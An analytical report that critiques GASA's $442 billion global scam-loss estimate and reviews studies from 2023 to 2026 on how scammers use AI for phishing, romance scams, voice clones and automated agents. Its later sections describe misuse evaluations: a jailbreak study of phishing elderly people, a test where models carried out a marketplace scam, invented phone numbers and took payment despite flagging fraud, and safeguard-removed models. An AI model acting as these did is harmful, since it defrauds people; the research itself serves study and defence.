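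Because question 13 includes recovered money, the $442 billion is a gross figure, larger than the amount victims finally lost or the amount criminals kept. The difference may be substantial. In New Zealand, according to GASA, 10% of those who had lost money told Opinium that the payment service had blocked the transfer before it reached the scammer, and another 17% got everything back. The shares in Denmark were 8% and 16%. So about a quarter of the people behind these two national totals ended up with no loss. The national editions don't report how large their sums were, and nobody can calculate a net total without that information.

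### Whether the survey measured AI

The survey did not ask about AI. The global report prints results for questions 1 to 11 and 13 to 27, none of which is about AI. The Danish edition also includes question 12, on how victims had discovered the scam, and question 28, on whether respondents had ever deceived anyone themselves. The only remaining gap is a possible question 4B, since the published question is labelled 4A. Question 4A was about which global platforms scammers had used, so any 4B was probably about local ones.

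No answer option mentions AI either, though two are related to it. 21% of victims chose "the scam was very realistic or believable" as the main reason they were scammed, but that option could describe a skilled human caller as well as a cloned voice. The other option, checking an offer for spelling and grammar mistakes, is a method that 27% of adults use and that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) rates as having low effectiveness. Language models are a good reason for that rating because they write fluently in most languages, but GASA doesn't give its reasons. How people check an offer also isn't evidence of how scammers wrote it.

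In question 9, victims described the scam in their own words and could have mentioned AI unprompted. GASA printed seven of these descriptions in the global report and four each in the Danish and New Zealand editions. They cover undelivered goods, fake tax debts, a crypto investment and a stolen card number, and none mentions AI. Fifteen hand-picked examples can't show how common AI was, especially since victims often can't tell it was used. The report doesn't include a count of AI mentions across all the descriptions, which would at least show how many victims suspected it.

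GASA's questionnaire a year earlier included two questions on AI. The answers were weak evidence, but the survey behind the $442 billion doesn't even give the share of respondents who thought they had encountered an AI-made message.

The report prints short statements by companies and public bodies between its chapters of results, and several mention AI. Emmanuel Kessler of the European police agency Europol writes that criminals use generative AI to make convincing phishing messages and deepfakes. Ravi Govindaraju of the bank JPMorganChase expects highly realistic impersonations as the technology advances. Laura Quevedo of Mastercard lists AI, psychological manipulation and international criminal groups among the forces behind the rapid change in scams. Nuno Sebastião, the head of Feedzai, which sells AI defences to banks, writes that criminal groups increasingly trade AI models and that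 AI must become banks' standard defence. Amazon and the Canadian Bankers Association mention AI only as a means of detection.

None of these contributors cites an answer from the survey or gives a figure for the losses that AI caused. They may still be right, and Europol in particular has its own investigations to draw on. GASA's managing director, Jorij Abraham, also said little about AI when he presented the results. His remarks in the press release mention it once, in brackets, where he calls for better ways to "recognize and block (AI) scams".

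## How far the $442 billion can be trusted

GASA's arithmetic is correct, so any weakness in the $442 billion comes from the survey answers or from extrapolating from 46,000 respondents to billions of adults. The effect of most of the likely errors can be roughly estimated.

### One answer, ten billion dollars

Each of the 2,500 American respondents represented about 106,800 adults, so one more reported loss of $100,000 would raise the national total by $10.7 billion, or 16%. In India and China, a reported loss of $10,000 would have about the same effect.

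*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 paper by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, described this weakness long before GASA ran its first survey. It argued that a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of money. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the country's wealth. In a good sample of 1,000 households, about ten answers therefore determine a third of the estimate of total wealth, while 900 answers determine the bottom third. Losses to cybercrime are often even more concentrated, and most people have none to report. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on only 20 answers, and half of it may come from one person.

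One or two answers have distorted the results of even careful surveys. In 1983 a single wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the Federal Reserve's estimate of American household wealth. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked nearly 5,000 people about identity theft and threw out two answers, one of them apparently a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The FTC's other estimates were $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, and identity theft is unlikely to have fallen by two thirds and then more than tripled.

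Florêncio and Herley took their title from surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. The two averages have to be equal, so some of the answers must be wrong. The gap almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men who report very large numbers create most of it. In loss surveys, a few very large answers can inflate the average in the same way, but there is no second group to check them against.

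Florêncio and Herley wrote of cybercrime surveys that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), a blog post by a colleague whose book they had cited in support, argued for a small exception. There is a good case for one here, because false answers distort percentages much less than dollar totals. One false answer can change the American loss rate by at most 0.04 percentage points, but it can change an untrimmed mean by any amount. GASA also had 10,732 loss reports, far more than the surveys that Florêncio and Herley examined. However, they also advised readers to discard any estimate published without the median or some other measure of concentration. GASA's estimate fails that test, because its *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) gives mean losses for 20 markets and no medians.

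In 2012 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues also examined what counts as a "loss", separating criminals' revenue from victims' direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. GASA's question blurs the first two because GASA asked respondents to include money they had got back. The difference can be large. Florêncio and Herley point out that in the FTC's 2006 survey the median thief obtained $500 and the median victim lost nothing.

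### What trimming cures and what it cuts away

Trimming deals well with a single absurd answer. Suppose GASA drops the top 2% of the 558 American loss reports, which is 11 of them, and somebody enters $100,000 by mistake. The false answer is dropped in place of the smallest of the original 11, which goes back into the calculation. If that answer is $10,000, the national total rises by $1.1 billion, instead of the $10.7 billion it would rise without trimming.

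The price is that real losses go too, and with them a large part of the money. Florêncio and Herley model concentrated quantities with a Pareto distribution, in which the share W belonging to the top fraction P is

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the greater the concentration. They give α for American wealth, for a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner and for complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. With GASA's cutoffs, the formula gives the share of the money that trimming would remove even if every answer were true.

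| Losses as concentrated as | α | Removed by cutting the top 2% | Removed by cutting the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American household wealth | 2.32 | 39% | 48% |
| Losses in Gartner's phishing survey | 2.13 | 64% | 71% |
| Losses in FBI complaints | 2.05 | 83% | 87% |

In the first case, the untrimmed total would be 1.6 to 1.9 times the published one, and in the last case roughly six or seven times. The mean American loss fell by 69% between GASA's 2024 and 2025 editions, which would fit the middle row, although GASA changed other things at the same time.

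Australian complaints also suggest that trimming lowers the average loss substantially. The average loss reported to the government's Scamwatch service in the first half of 2025 was 12,212 Australian dollars, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. GASA's mean for Australia was US$2,384, or about 3,700 Australian dollars. Part of that gap must arise because people are more willing to report big losses, so the gap is only an upper limit on the effect of trimming.

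Even after trimming, the estimates have a wide margin of error. If the remaining American losses have a standard deviation of twice their mean, a modest assumption for data of this kind, the usual 95% margin of error on the $64.8 billion is about 18% either way, or $53 billion to $77 billion. For a market with 1,000 respondents and 200 loss reports, it is about 30%. The formulas for these margins strictly apply only to probability samples, so the true uncertainty is larger. GASA gives no range for its figure, whereas a United Nations office estimated 2025 scam losses in the Asia-Pacific region at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to Geo News' *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026).

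### Losses that never happened

Trimming does not remove false answers that look ordinary. If 1% of the American respondents, or 25 people, reported a loss they had not had, they would add 2.7 million nonexistent victims to the estimate. At the average loss of $1,087, that comes to $2.9 billion, or 4.5% of the American total. If the false answers averaged $5,000, it would be $13.4 billion, or 21%.

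Because 23% of respondents reported a loss, a false-positive rate of 1% has a limited effect here. Florêncio and Herley were worried about rarer crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up their reports, half of the reports may be false. It is unclear whether much more than 1% of respondents in this survey made false reports.

People on online panels usually earn a small reward for each survey, and some click through without reading. The average respondent to GASA's question about types of scam ticked nearly five of the twelve, which seems at least partly due to people ticking boxes indiscriminately. GASA mentions "more thorough data cleansing" but describes only the removal of high amounts.

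Other respondents may have honestly reported something that was not a scam. Florêncio and Herley warned that people would report a bad online auction or a quarrel with a shop as fraud. GASA's definition of a shopping scam, the most common type in the survey, makes this mistake easy because it includes paying for any product "that you never received". One American described ordering from a company that seemed reliable and never getting the product. The cause may have been a scam, a bankrupt shop or a lost parcel.

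The panel may also have contained too many real victims. People who spend a lot of time online and give personal details to strangers for small rewards are presumably easier for scammers to reach. Suppose victims were twice as likely as other adults to be in the sample, and the true loss rate was 12.5%. The survey would then find

(12.5% × 2) ÷ (12.5% × 2 + 87.5%) = 22.2%

which is almost exactly the American result. The national total would be $36 billion instead of $65 billion. The survey's quotas do not correct this, because the difference lies in how people behave online. Nobody knows the real ratio for Opinium's panels, but the loss rate did turn out to be fragile. When GASA introduced stricter questions in 2026, the share of adults who had lost money came out at 9%, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.

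Respondents may also misremember when they lost money. They had to decide whether a loss fell within the past 12 months, and people often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping. If losses occur at a steady rate, each extra month of losses included by mistake adds about 8% to the total. Forgetting lowers the total, but people are more likely to forget a $20 loss than a $2,000 one, so it does not fully offset telescoping.

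The amounts can be wrong too. GASA acknowledges in *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 article on its new method, that some victims struggle to recall details or confuse promised profits with actual losses. This matters most for fake investments. Somebody who paid $2,000 into a fake trading platform and watched the balance grow to $20,000 may well feel that they lost $20,000. In its 2025 survey, GASA asked only how much money people had lost, with no step to separate what they had paid in from the profits they had been shown.

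### Eleven per cent of GDP

The oddest results in the 2025 report compare losses with the size of each economy. GASA puts losses at 11.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in Nigeria and 10.9% in Kenya. Pakistan is third at 2.5%, while the figure is 2.1% in Malaysia and 0.2% in the United States. GASA says developing countries, Nigeria and Kenya in particular, are "taking a disproportionately large hit".

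Kenya's GDP is roughly $120 billion, so losses of 10.9% of GDP would be about $13 billion. If 53% of its roughly 31 million adults lost money, there would be about 16 million victims, each losing about $800 on average. That fits GASA's rankings by mean loss. Kenya is in neither the ten highest nor the ten lowest markets, so its mean is between $192 and $1,087.

A loss of $800 would be about 40% of a year's income for the average Kenyan. This is based on *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025), which treats $100 as one twentieth of national income per head. The researchers interviewed 1,000 users of mobile money and similar services in person, at markets in two cities and two rural counties. 81% said it would be difficult to find $100 within 30 days in an emergency. Only 14% had lost money to fraud in the past year, and the median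 loss was $19.

A mean can be far above a median, so the $19 and the $800 are not directly comparable. But in the surveys that Florêncio and Herley reviewed, the highest ratio of mean to median was about 14. Multiplying Kenya's $19 median by 14 gives a mean of $266. If 14% of all adults were victims, the national loss would be about $1.2 billion, or 1% of GDP. GASA's estimate is eleven times as high. Blackmon and colleagues warn that their sample is not nationally representative, and they asked about financial services rather than every kind of scam. Still, half of their respondents lived in the two largest cities, compared with a quarter of such users nationally, so the sample was not skewed toward people whom scammers can't reach.

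The official household survey had similar results. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Launch Presentation* (2024) describes a random sample of 28,275 households across all 47 counties. Among users of mobile money, 9.8% had lost money from their accounts, according to FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024). That figure excludes scams paid for in other ways, but more than half of people in Kenya use mobile money every day, so it is hard to reconcile with 53%.

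GASA's numbers resemble those from consumer surveys by the credit-reporting firm TransUnion. In one survey, 45% of Kenyans said they had lost money to fraud in the past year, The Star (2025) reported, although only 11% said they had fallen victim to it. The two questions may have covered different periods. In a later TransUnion survey of 495 people, the stated loss was 108,132 shillings (about $830), according to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish. That is close to the $800 implied by GASA's figures. But TransUnion presumably reached the same sort of well-connected consumer as GASA did, so the agreement probably reflects a shared bias.

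Extending such consumers' answers to the whole country would produce much of the excess. Suppose 40% of Kenyan adults are online and lose money exactly as GASA's respondents did, while 10% of the others lose $19 each. The national loss would then be $5.3 billion, or 4.4% of GDP, instead of $13 billion. This is still far above what the in-person interviews suggest, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, perhaps panel members who are richer than the average Kenyan internet user, or false and exaggerated answers.

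The previous edition gives another reason to doubt the GDP shares. In 2024 GASA put losses in Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa at between 3% and 4% of GDP, according to an article by Tanimu on the Nigerian site Daybreak. A year later its estimate for Kenya had roughly tripled, while South Africa's had fallen below the 0.7% needed to make the top ten. Changes in scamming in the two countries are unlikely to explain both movements.

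Kenya and Nigeria together account for about $35 billion to $40 billion of the $442 billion, depending on which estimate of Nigeria's GDP one uses, so removing both entirely would leave about $400 billion. India is the larger worry, because GASA's 1.3% of GDP comes to around $50 billion there and many adults are also offline. If a third of a country's adults are offline and lose almost nothing to scams, its total should be reduced by a third.

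### Losses the survey missed

Shame is the best-known reason for undercounting, but it probably affects complaints more than anonymous web surveys. Among respondents who had told nobody about a scam, 6% said they were ashamed to report it, and 16% gave some emotional reason, according to GASA. These people still admitted the scam to Opinium. Anyone too ashamed to tell Opinium is missing from both the percentages and the total. The retired man in the Fortune article, who hid his $800,000 loss from most of his family, could have been left out of the estimate either by denying the loss or by reporting it and having his answer trimmed.

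Some victims do not know they have been scammed. A person in the middle of a long investment scam still sees profits on the screen and has nothing to report. This mostly shifts the loss to a later survey, because the victim finds out when trying to withdraw the money. A donor to a fake charity may never find out, in which case no survey will record the loss.

The sample also appears to have too few old people, with only 5% of respondents over 70. Europeans made up 38% of the sample, and about a sixth of European adults are over 70, so Europeans over 70 alone should have made up more than 6% of it. Older people often have savings that a scammer can take all at once. The survey doesn't show that they lose more on average, since the British and Danish results by age contradict each other, but with so few older respondents it was unlikely to capture their largest losses.

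Overcounting victims raises the total and cutting off large losses lowers it, and in the United States the two errors may nearly cancel out. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) put losses there at $68 billion for 2025, close to GASA's $64.8 billion, even though it found that only 6% of adults had been scammed, compared with GASA's 22%. The match is partly luck, given such different sets of victims, and may not hold elsewhere. Overcounting clearly has the larger effect in Kenya and Nigeria, while cutting off large losses may well matter more in rich countries with many large investment losses. GASA's survey is reasonable evidence that people in these 42 markets lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year to scams, before refunds, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish $442 billion from $250 billion or $900 billion.

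### The missing 57%

The harshest public criticism came from Eric Priezkalns, a former risk manager for telecoms companies who publishes the trade site Commsrisk. He noticed that GASA's total had fallen by $588 billion, or 57%, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and that nobody had celebrated. GASA had repeatedly put the earlier total, about $1 trillion, in headlines, but the new total appeared several pages into the 2025 report. Priezkalns wrote that an organisation that doesn't explain such a change "cannot be trusted to impartially explain other trends in criminal activity".

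GASA did, however, list its changes of method in the notes at the back of the 2025 report, where it also warned about comparisons with earlier years. Priezkalns doesn't mention these notes, which answer the most serious part of the charge, that GASA gave no reason for a huge fall in its own figures.

They answer it only partly, because GASA does not state the old total beside the new one or estimate how much each change contributed. A reader therefore can't tell whether actual losses rose or fell. The explanation was also missing from the places where most people would have come across the report. GASA opened its press release with the shares of adults who had experienced a scam or lost money, and the list of key takeaways from Feedzai (2025) omits the dollar total.

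Priezkalns is right about a more damaging problem, which is that the caution applied in only one direction. When GASA presented the American edition, it wrote that the numbers were "getting worse, not better", although its estimate of American losses had more than halved since the 2023 survey. Netsafe likewise announced a rise for New Zealand. Both treated the figures as a trend when they rose or could be described as rising, but GASA did not announce the larger fall.

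The 2025 report has other signs of haste. In the text, GASA names Denmark as the European country where most people lost money, but the chart shows Ireland. GASA also writes that two thirds of Argentine victims report to nobody, but its chart shows 24%. Two guest contributors use much larger totals for American losses than the survey's $64.8 billion, and GASA prints them without comment. Ravi Govindaraju of JPMorganChase cites an FTC estimate of up to $158 billion a year, and Kate Griffin of the Aspen Institute writes that a 25% reduction would cost criminals nearly $40 billion, which implies a total of about $160 billion.

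### Who pays for the number

Priezkalns also criticized the funding behind the research. Feedzai, the partner for the 2024 and 2025 editions, had been valued at $2 billion on expectations of how much crime its AI would prevent, and Commsrisk asked whether that valuation would now be halved as well. Priezkalns objected to Meta's prominence among GASA's sponsors and suspected that companies were using the alliance to improve their reputations.

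Conflicts of interest are an old complaint about the whole field. Florêncio and Herley quote earlier researchers who found that many of the available statistics came from security vendors or police forces with an interest in over- or under-reporting. Feedzai's interest is plain in the foreword to the 2025 report, where it calls for banks to adopt AI.

But the evidence that sponsors influenced the estimate is weak. The 2025 changes cut the headline figure by more than half, and a company selling fraud detection would not have wanted that. GASA also went against Meta's interests by reporting that scammers used WhatsApp and Facebook, both owned by Meta, more than any other platforms, and by recommending that service providers be liable for fraud committed through them. Commercial interest better explains why GASA and its partners publicised the trillion-dollar figures in 2024 but not the later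 fall.

The arrangement has continued with different companies. In 2024, Jorij Abraham sold ScamAdviser to Gogolook, the Taiwanese company behind Whoscall. GASA says Gogolook has since worked with it and Mastercard on the 2026 report for the Philippines. The partner for the global edition of November 2026, announced in GASA's *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), was Outseer, which like Feedzai sells fraud prevention to banks.

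## What AI does for scammers: uses and experiments from 2023 to 2026

GASA's 2025 survey had no questions about AI, so evidence of what AI does for scammers has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from interviews with people who have worked in scam compounds, and most of the rest from experiments in which researchers imitate part of a scam on volunteers, employees or AI models. The interviews show how criminals use AI but not how much more they earn with it. The experiments produce exact counts of clicks, correct guesses or imaginary payments, but they don't measure stolen money.

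### Where AI fits into a scam

A scammer has to find a target, make contact, win the target's trust, get a payment and move the money out of reach. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes who does this work, based on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders of the romance-baiting business, its term for pig butchering. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them victims of trafficking, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust. The other 13% ran the business, extracted the money, laundered it and maintained the technology.

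| Stage | What AI changes | What the scammer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Research on each person takes seconds and costs cents | Lists of addresses or phone numbers |
| First contact | Fluent messages in many languages and versions | Accounts and web domains that get past filters |
| Building trust | Faster replies, a consistent persona, a fake face or voice on short calls | Workers to run the chats, in the compounds studied |
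| Taking payment | Little so far | Skilled staff, and a fake shop or trading platform |
| Moving the money | Little that these studies document | Bank accounts, crypto wallets and launderers |

AI could save scammers the most money in the stages that employ the most people. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs hand a victim over to senior specialists for the decisive payment, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. These specialists judge the victim's mood, answer objections and invent reasons why a withdrawal has failed. AI could save little on other costs at this stage, since one trafficking victim said that a copy of a fake trading website cost a little over $200.

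Scammers also need a way to receive the money. Victims in GASA's survey most often paid by bank transfer, which a scammer can receive only through an account that the bank hasn't yet frozen. AI may help forge the documents for opening such an account, but scammers still need the account and people to empty it. If AI doubled the number of victims ready to pay, a gang might need more accounts and launderers before its income could double.

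### Written messages

Scammers can use a language model to write fluently in languages they don't speak and to vary the wording of their messages, so that filters have no fixed text to match. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the security company Akamai's claim that criminals use AI to "produce multilingual lures at scale" and that this drastically lowers their costs. But Akamai sells protection against such attacks, and the article gives no figure for the savings.

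Experiments with phishing emails give firmer numbers, although the early ones are now out of date. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), emails written by a GPT model got clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules and 19–28% for generic phishing emails.

A year later, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities and split into four groups. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of its group, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The AI tool also searched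 the web for information about each target, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same percentages, but the AI emails came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With about 25 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The comparison also favoured AI, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tool tailored each message to its recipient. The tie suggests that AI can match a good template, but doesn't show that it can match an expert who researches every target.

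Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training and presented the results at a conference in August 2026, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where two of them work.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked |
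|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researcher, who spent seven minutes on each target, did more than twice as well as the AI. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on an attacker's own computer, so the best commercial models would probably have narrowed the gap.

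The paper's conclusion that personalisation almost triples the click rate overstates its effect. Only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, whereas most of the generic emails went to employees without any. A fairer comparison is with the 600 employees who had public information online but received a generic email as a control. About 7% of them clicked when AI had written the generic email, and 5% when a person had. Personalisation raised the click rate to about one and a half to two times these levels.

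More information about an employee did not make the emails better. Employees with the most material online clicked 6.3% of the time, about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles, which made the messages vaguer. People with a large public profile may also be more careful.

A survey of 180 American workers supports the first explanation. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed each worker about eight AI-written messages containing different amounts of detail about their job. Each of the three increases in detail made the messages 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that participants intended to click by 28%. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made participants suspicious. The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, so their answers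 do not predict how they would respond to real phishing.

AI's clearest advantage is its low price. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents on each personalised email, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. If a person paid $20 an hour spends seven minutes on each email and 24.2% of recipients click, each click costs $9.64. For a gang that spends $2 an hour on a trafficked worker, the cost falls to 96 cents. Mass email can be cheaper than either. At the price Bloomberg reported, one dollar for 10,000 addresses, a click costs a quarter of a cent if 4% of recipients click. Filters would stop many of those emails and raise the real cost, but personalised email is still worth paying for only if it reaches people whom mass email misses or who have more to lose.

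Older people often have more money to lose. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested 268 AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, but the rate per email sent was only 4.5%. The study calls them "compromised", although the link led to a page explaining the experiment. No group received human-written emails and there was no younger group, so the study cannot show that AI made the emails more effective or that age made the recipients more vulnerable. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

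Outside experiments, it is difficult to prove that AI wrote the message behind a particular loss. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident reports rarely specify which AI model the criminals used. Unless investigators seize the scammer's computer or the AI company checks its records, a claim that AI wrote the message is usually a guess based on how well the message was written.

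### Long conversations

Romance scams take weeks of daily chat, far more work than an email, so gangs have more to gain from using AI in them. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and draft replies based on the chat so far. At least three quarters of interviewees reported routine use of such language tools, and at least three quarters reported routine use of face swapping in short video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as using AI to help one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a romance scam that AI ran from start to finish.

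These accounts are stronger evidence that scammers use AI than any victim's suspicion, because they come from people who did the work. But the researchers found the 34 interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a representative sample of scam workers. Their accounts also don't tie AI to any particular victim's loss, or show how much less the victims would have lost without it.

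Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to see whether AI could build trust on its own. Twenty-two volunteers chatted by text with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that made small typing errors and delayed its replies. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks to try to befriend the volunteers. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

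In the experiment, 46% of the volunteers did what the AI partner asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. That is ten people against four, a difference of only six. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have found the AI's app more useful. But volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI partner, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

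The human partners were a weak substitute for real scammers because, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, they lacked months of practice and the pressure of forced labour. The experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people recognising it as AI, and such relationships are much of what low-level workers in a compound handle. It does not show whether the model would have outperformed an experienced scammer. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than transferring savings, a step the gangs reserve for specialists.

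Insiders said gangs had not automated more mainly because a trafficked worker was still cheaper than paying an AI company for automated access to its models. But the price of that access has been falling, and police raids on compounds make trafficked labor more expensive.

### Cloned voices and faked video

Cloning a voice has become cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes the robocall of January 2024 that imitated President Biden and told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. Investigators identified the man who made the fake, so the use of AI is beyond doubt. But the call was not a scam in the sense used here, because it included no request for money or information.

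Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played recordings to 604 listeners. Half of the listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, but typically only 11% of the time when the clips were of two different people who sounded alike. The other listeners judged whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

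These results come from short clips of strangers, lasting about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. They don't directly measure how well people would detect a call that imitates a daughter or a husband. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study from September 2025, suggests that people who know a voice well may be harder to fool with a clone. But a parent who hears what sounds like their child crying on a bad phone line is in no state to listen carefully, and no experiment could ethically reproduce that situation.

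Many scam calls do not need a cloned voice, because the victim has never heard the supposed bank clerk or tax officer before. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested generic AI voices. They had people and AI voices read the same four scam scripts, which included pauses and filler words, and played the 16 recordings to 22 listeners. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may partly reflect how natural those four sounded, but it suggests that hesitation and emotion, which listeners relied on heavily, are no longer useful clues.

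Training people to tell AI voices from real ones has not helped much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports modest gains from teaching people specific cues. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at distinguishing those voices from real ones. Calling the person back on a known number is safer because it works however good the imitation is.

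The best-known loss to faked video happened in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and then sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to the scammers. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake, and believed that the scammers had prepared the images and voices from existing recordings. Arup later confirmed that the scammers had used fake voices and images. The use of AI is therefore fairly well established, although the only public evidence is the accounts of the police and the company.

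Besides the deepfake, the scammers needed to know whom to approach in the finance department and to have bank accounts in Hong Kong ready to receive 15 separate transfers. The theft also depended on the company letting one employee send that much money. A second approval from someone outside the call could have stopped the payments, even though the faces were convincing.

Most compounds seem to use faked video more modestly. Gressel and colleagues describe short calls in which a scammer with a swapped face reassures a victim who has begun to doubt a text-only relationship. The face makes the persona more believable, but most of the persuasion happens in the weeks of chat before and after the call.

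### Automated agents

An automated agent conducts the conversation itself instead of helping a worker do so. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an early test in which AI bots phoned volunteers who did not know the callers were machines. The bots obtained sensitive information at substantial rates, according to Bhatti and colleagues, but the information was fictitious, so the volunteers had little reason to be careful with it.

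By late 2026, holding a conversation with the victim was no longer much of an obstacle for scammers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten current models would run a small marketplace scam without any attempt to get round their safeguards. Squire works at F-Secure, which sells security software. Each model played a seller who offered free garden furniture but asked for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from trusting to wary. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying, usually within three or four turns.

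The models differed widely:

- xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations.
- Meta's Muse Spark broke off about half of its conversations to warn the buyer, but received payment in 58 others.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer should pay nothing until delivery, and took an advance payment in 25 conversations.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can run on their own computers, took payment in 99.

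The wariest version of the buyer paid in 21% of the conversations where the model cooperated, compared with about 90% for the other versions. This buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and some models made it up. The buyer paid in all 24 conversations where Kimi or DeepSeek gave it an invented phone number. Over the whole experiment, the seller took the money in 133 conversations even though it had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages.

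The experiment measures whether a model will carry on with a scam, and it shows that a scammer has several models to choose from. The 61% is not a success rate against people, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. The same model also played both sides, so a gullible buyer can make a seller look skilful.

The other firm result is that all 1,200 conversations together cost $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A romance scam with a thousand times as much text as one of these conversations would cost about $15 at the same rate, or somewhat more because long chat histories make each reply more expensive. Victims' losses often reach tens of thousands of dollars. This suggests that the cost barrier insiders described in 2024 and 2025 is now much lower or gone.

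Squire notes that, outside the chat, a real scammer would still need a listing on a marketplace, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Each gives a platform or a bank an opportunity to step in. These opportunities may matter more now, since a single scammer with an automated agent can hold thousands of conversations but can't open thousands of bank accounts as easily.

### Safeguards and the developers' own reports

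Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a more reassuring conclusion than Squire. They tested how much 14 models help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and asked the models 12 fixed questions in sequence. This produced 20,088 graded answers.

In 88.5% of the answers, the model refused or gave only generic information. Material that a criminal could use straight away appeared in 5.6% of answers, rising to 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards. Two thirds of the answers offered no more information than an ordinary web search.

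The two studies differ mainly in the task they gave the models. Mai and colleagues tested whether a model teaches people how to commit fraud, which professional gangs have little need for because they have their own playbooks and training courses. Squire tested whether a model carries on the scammer's side of the conversation. The more recent study also used newer, more capable models.

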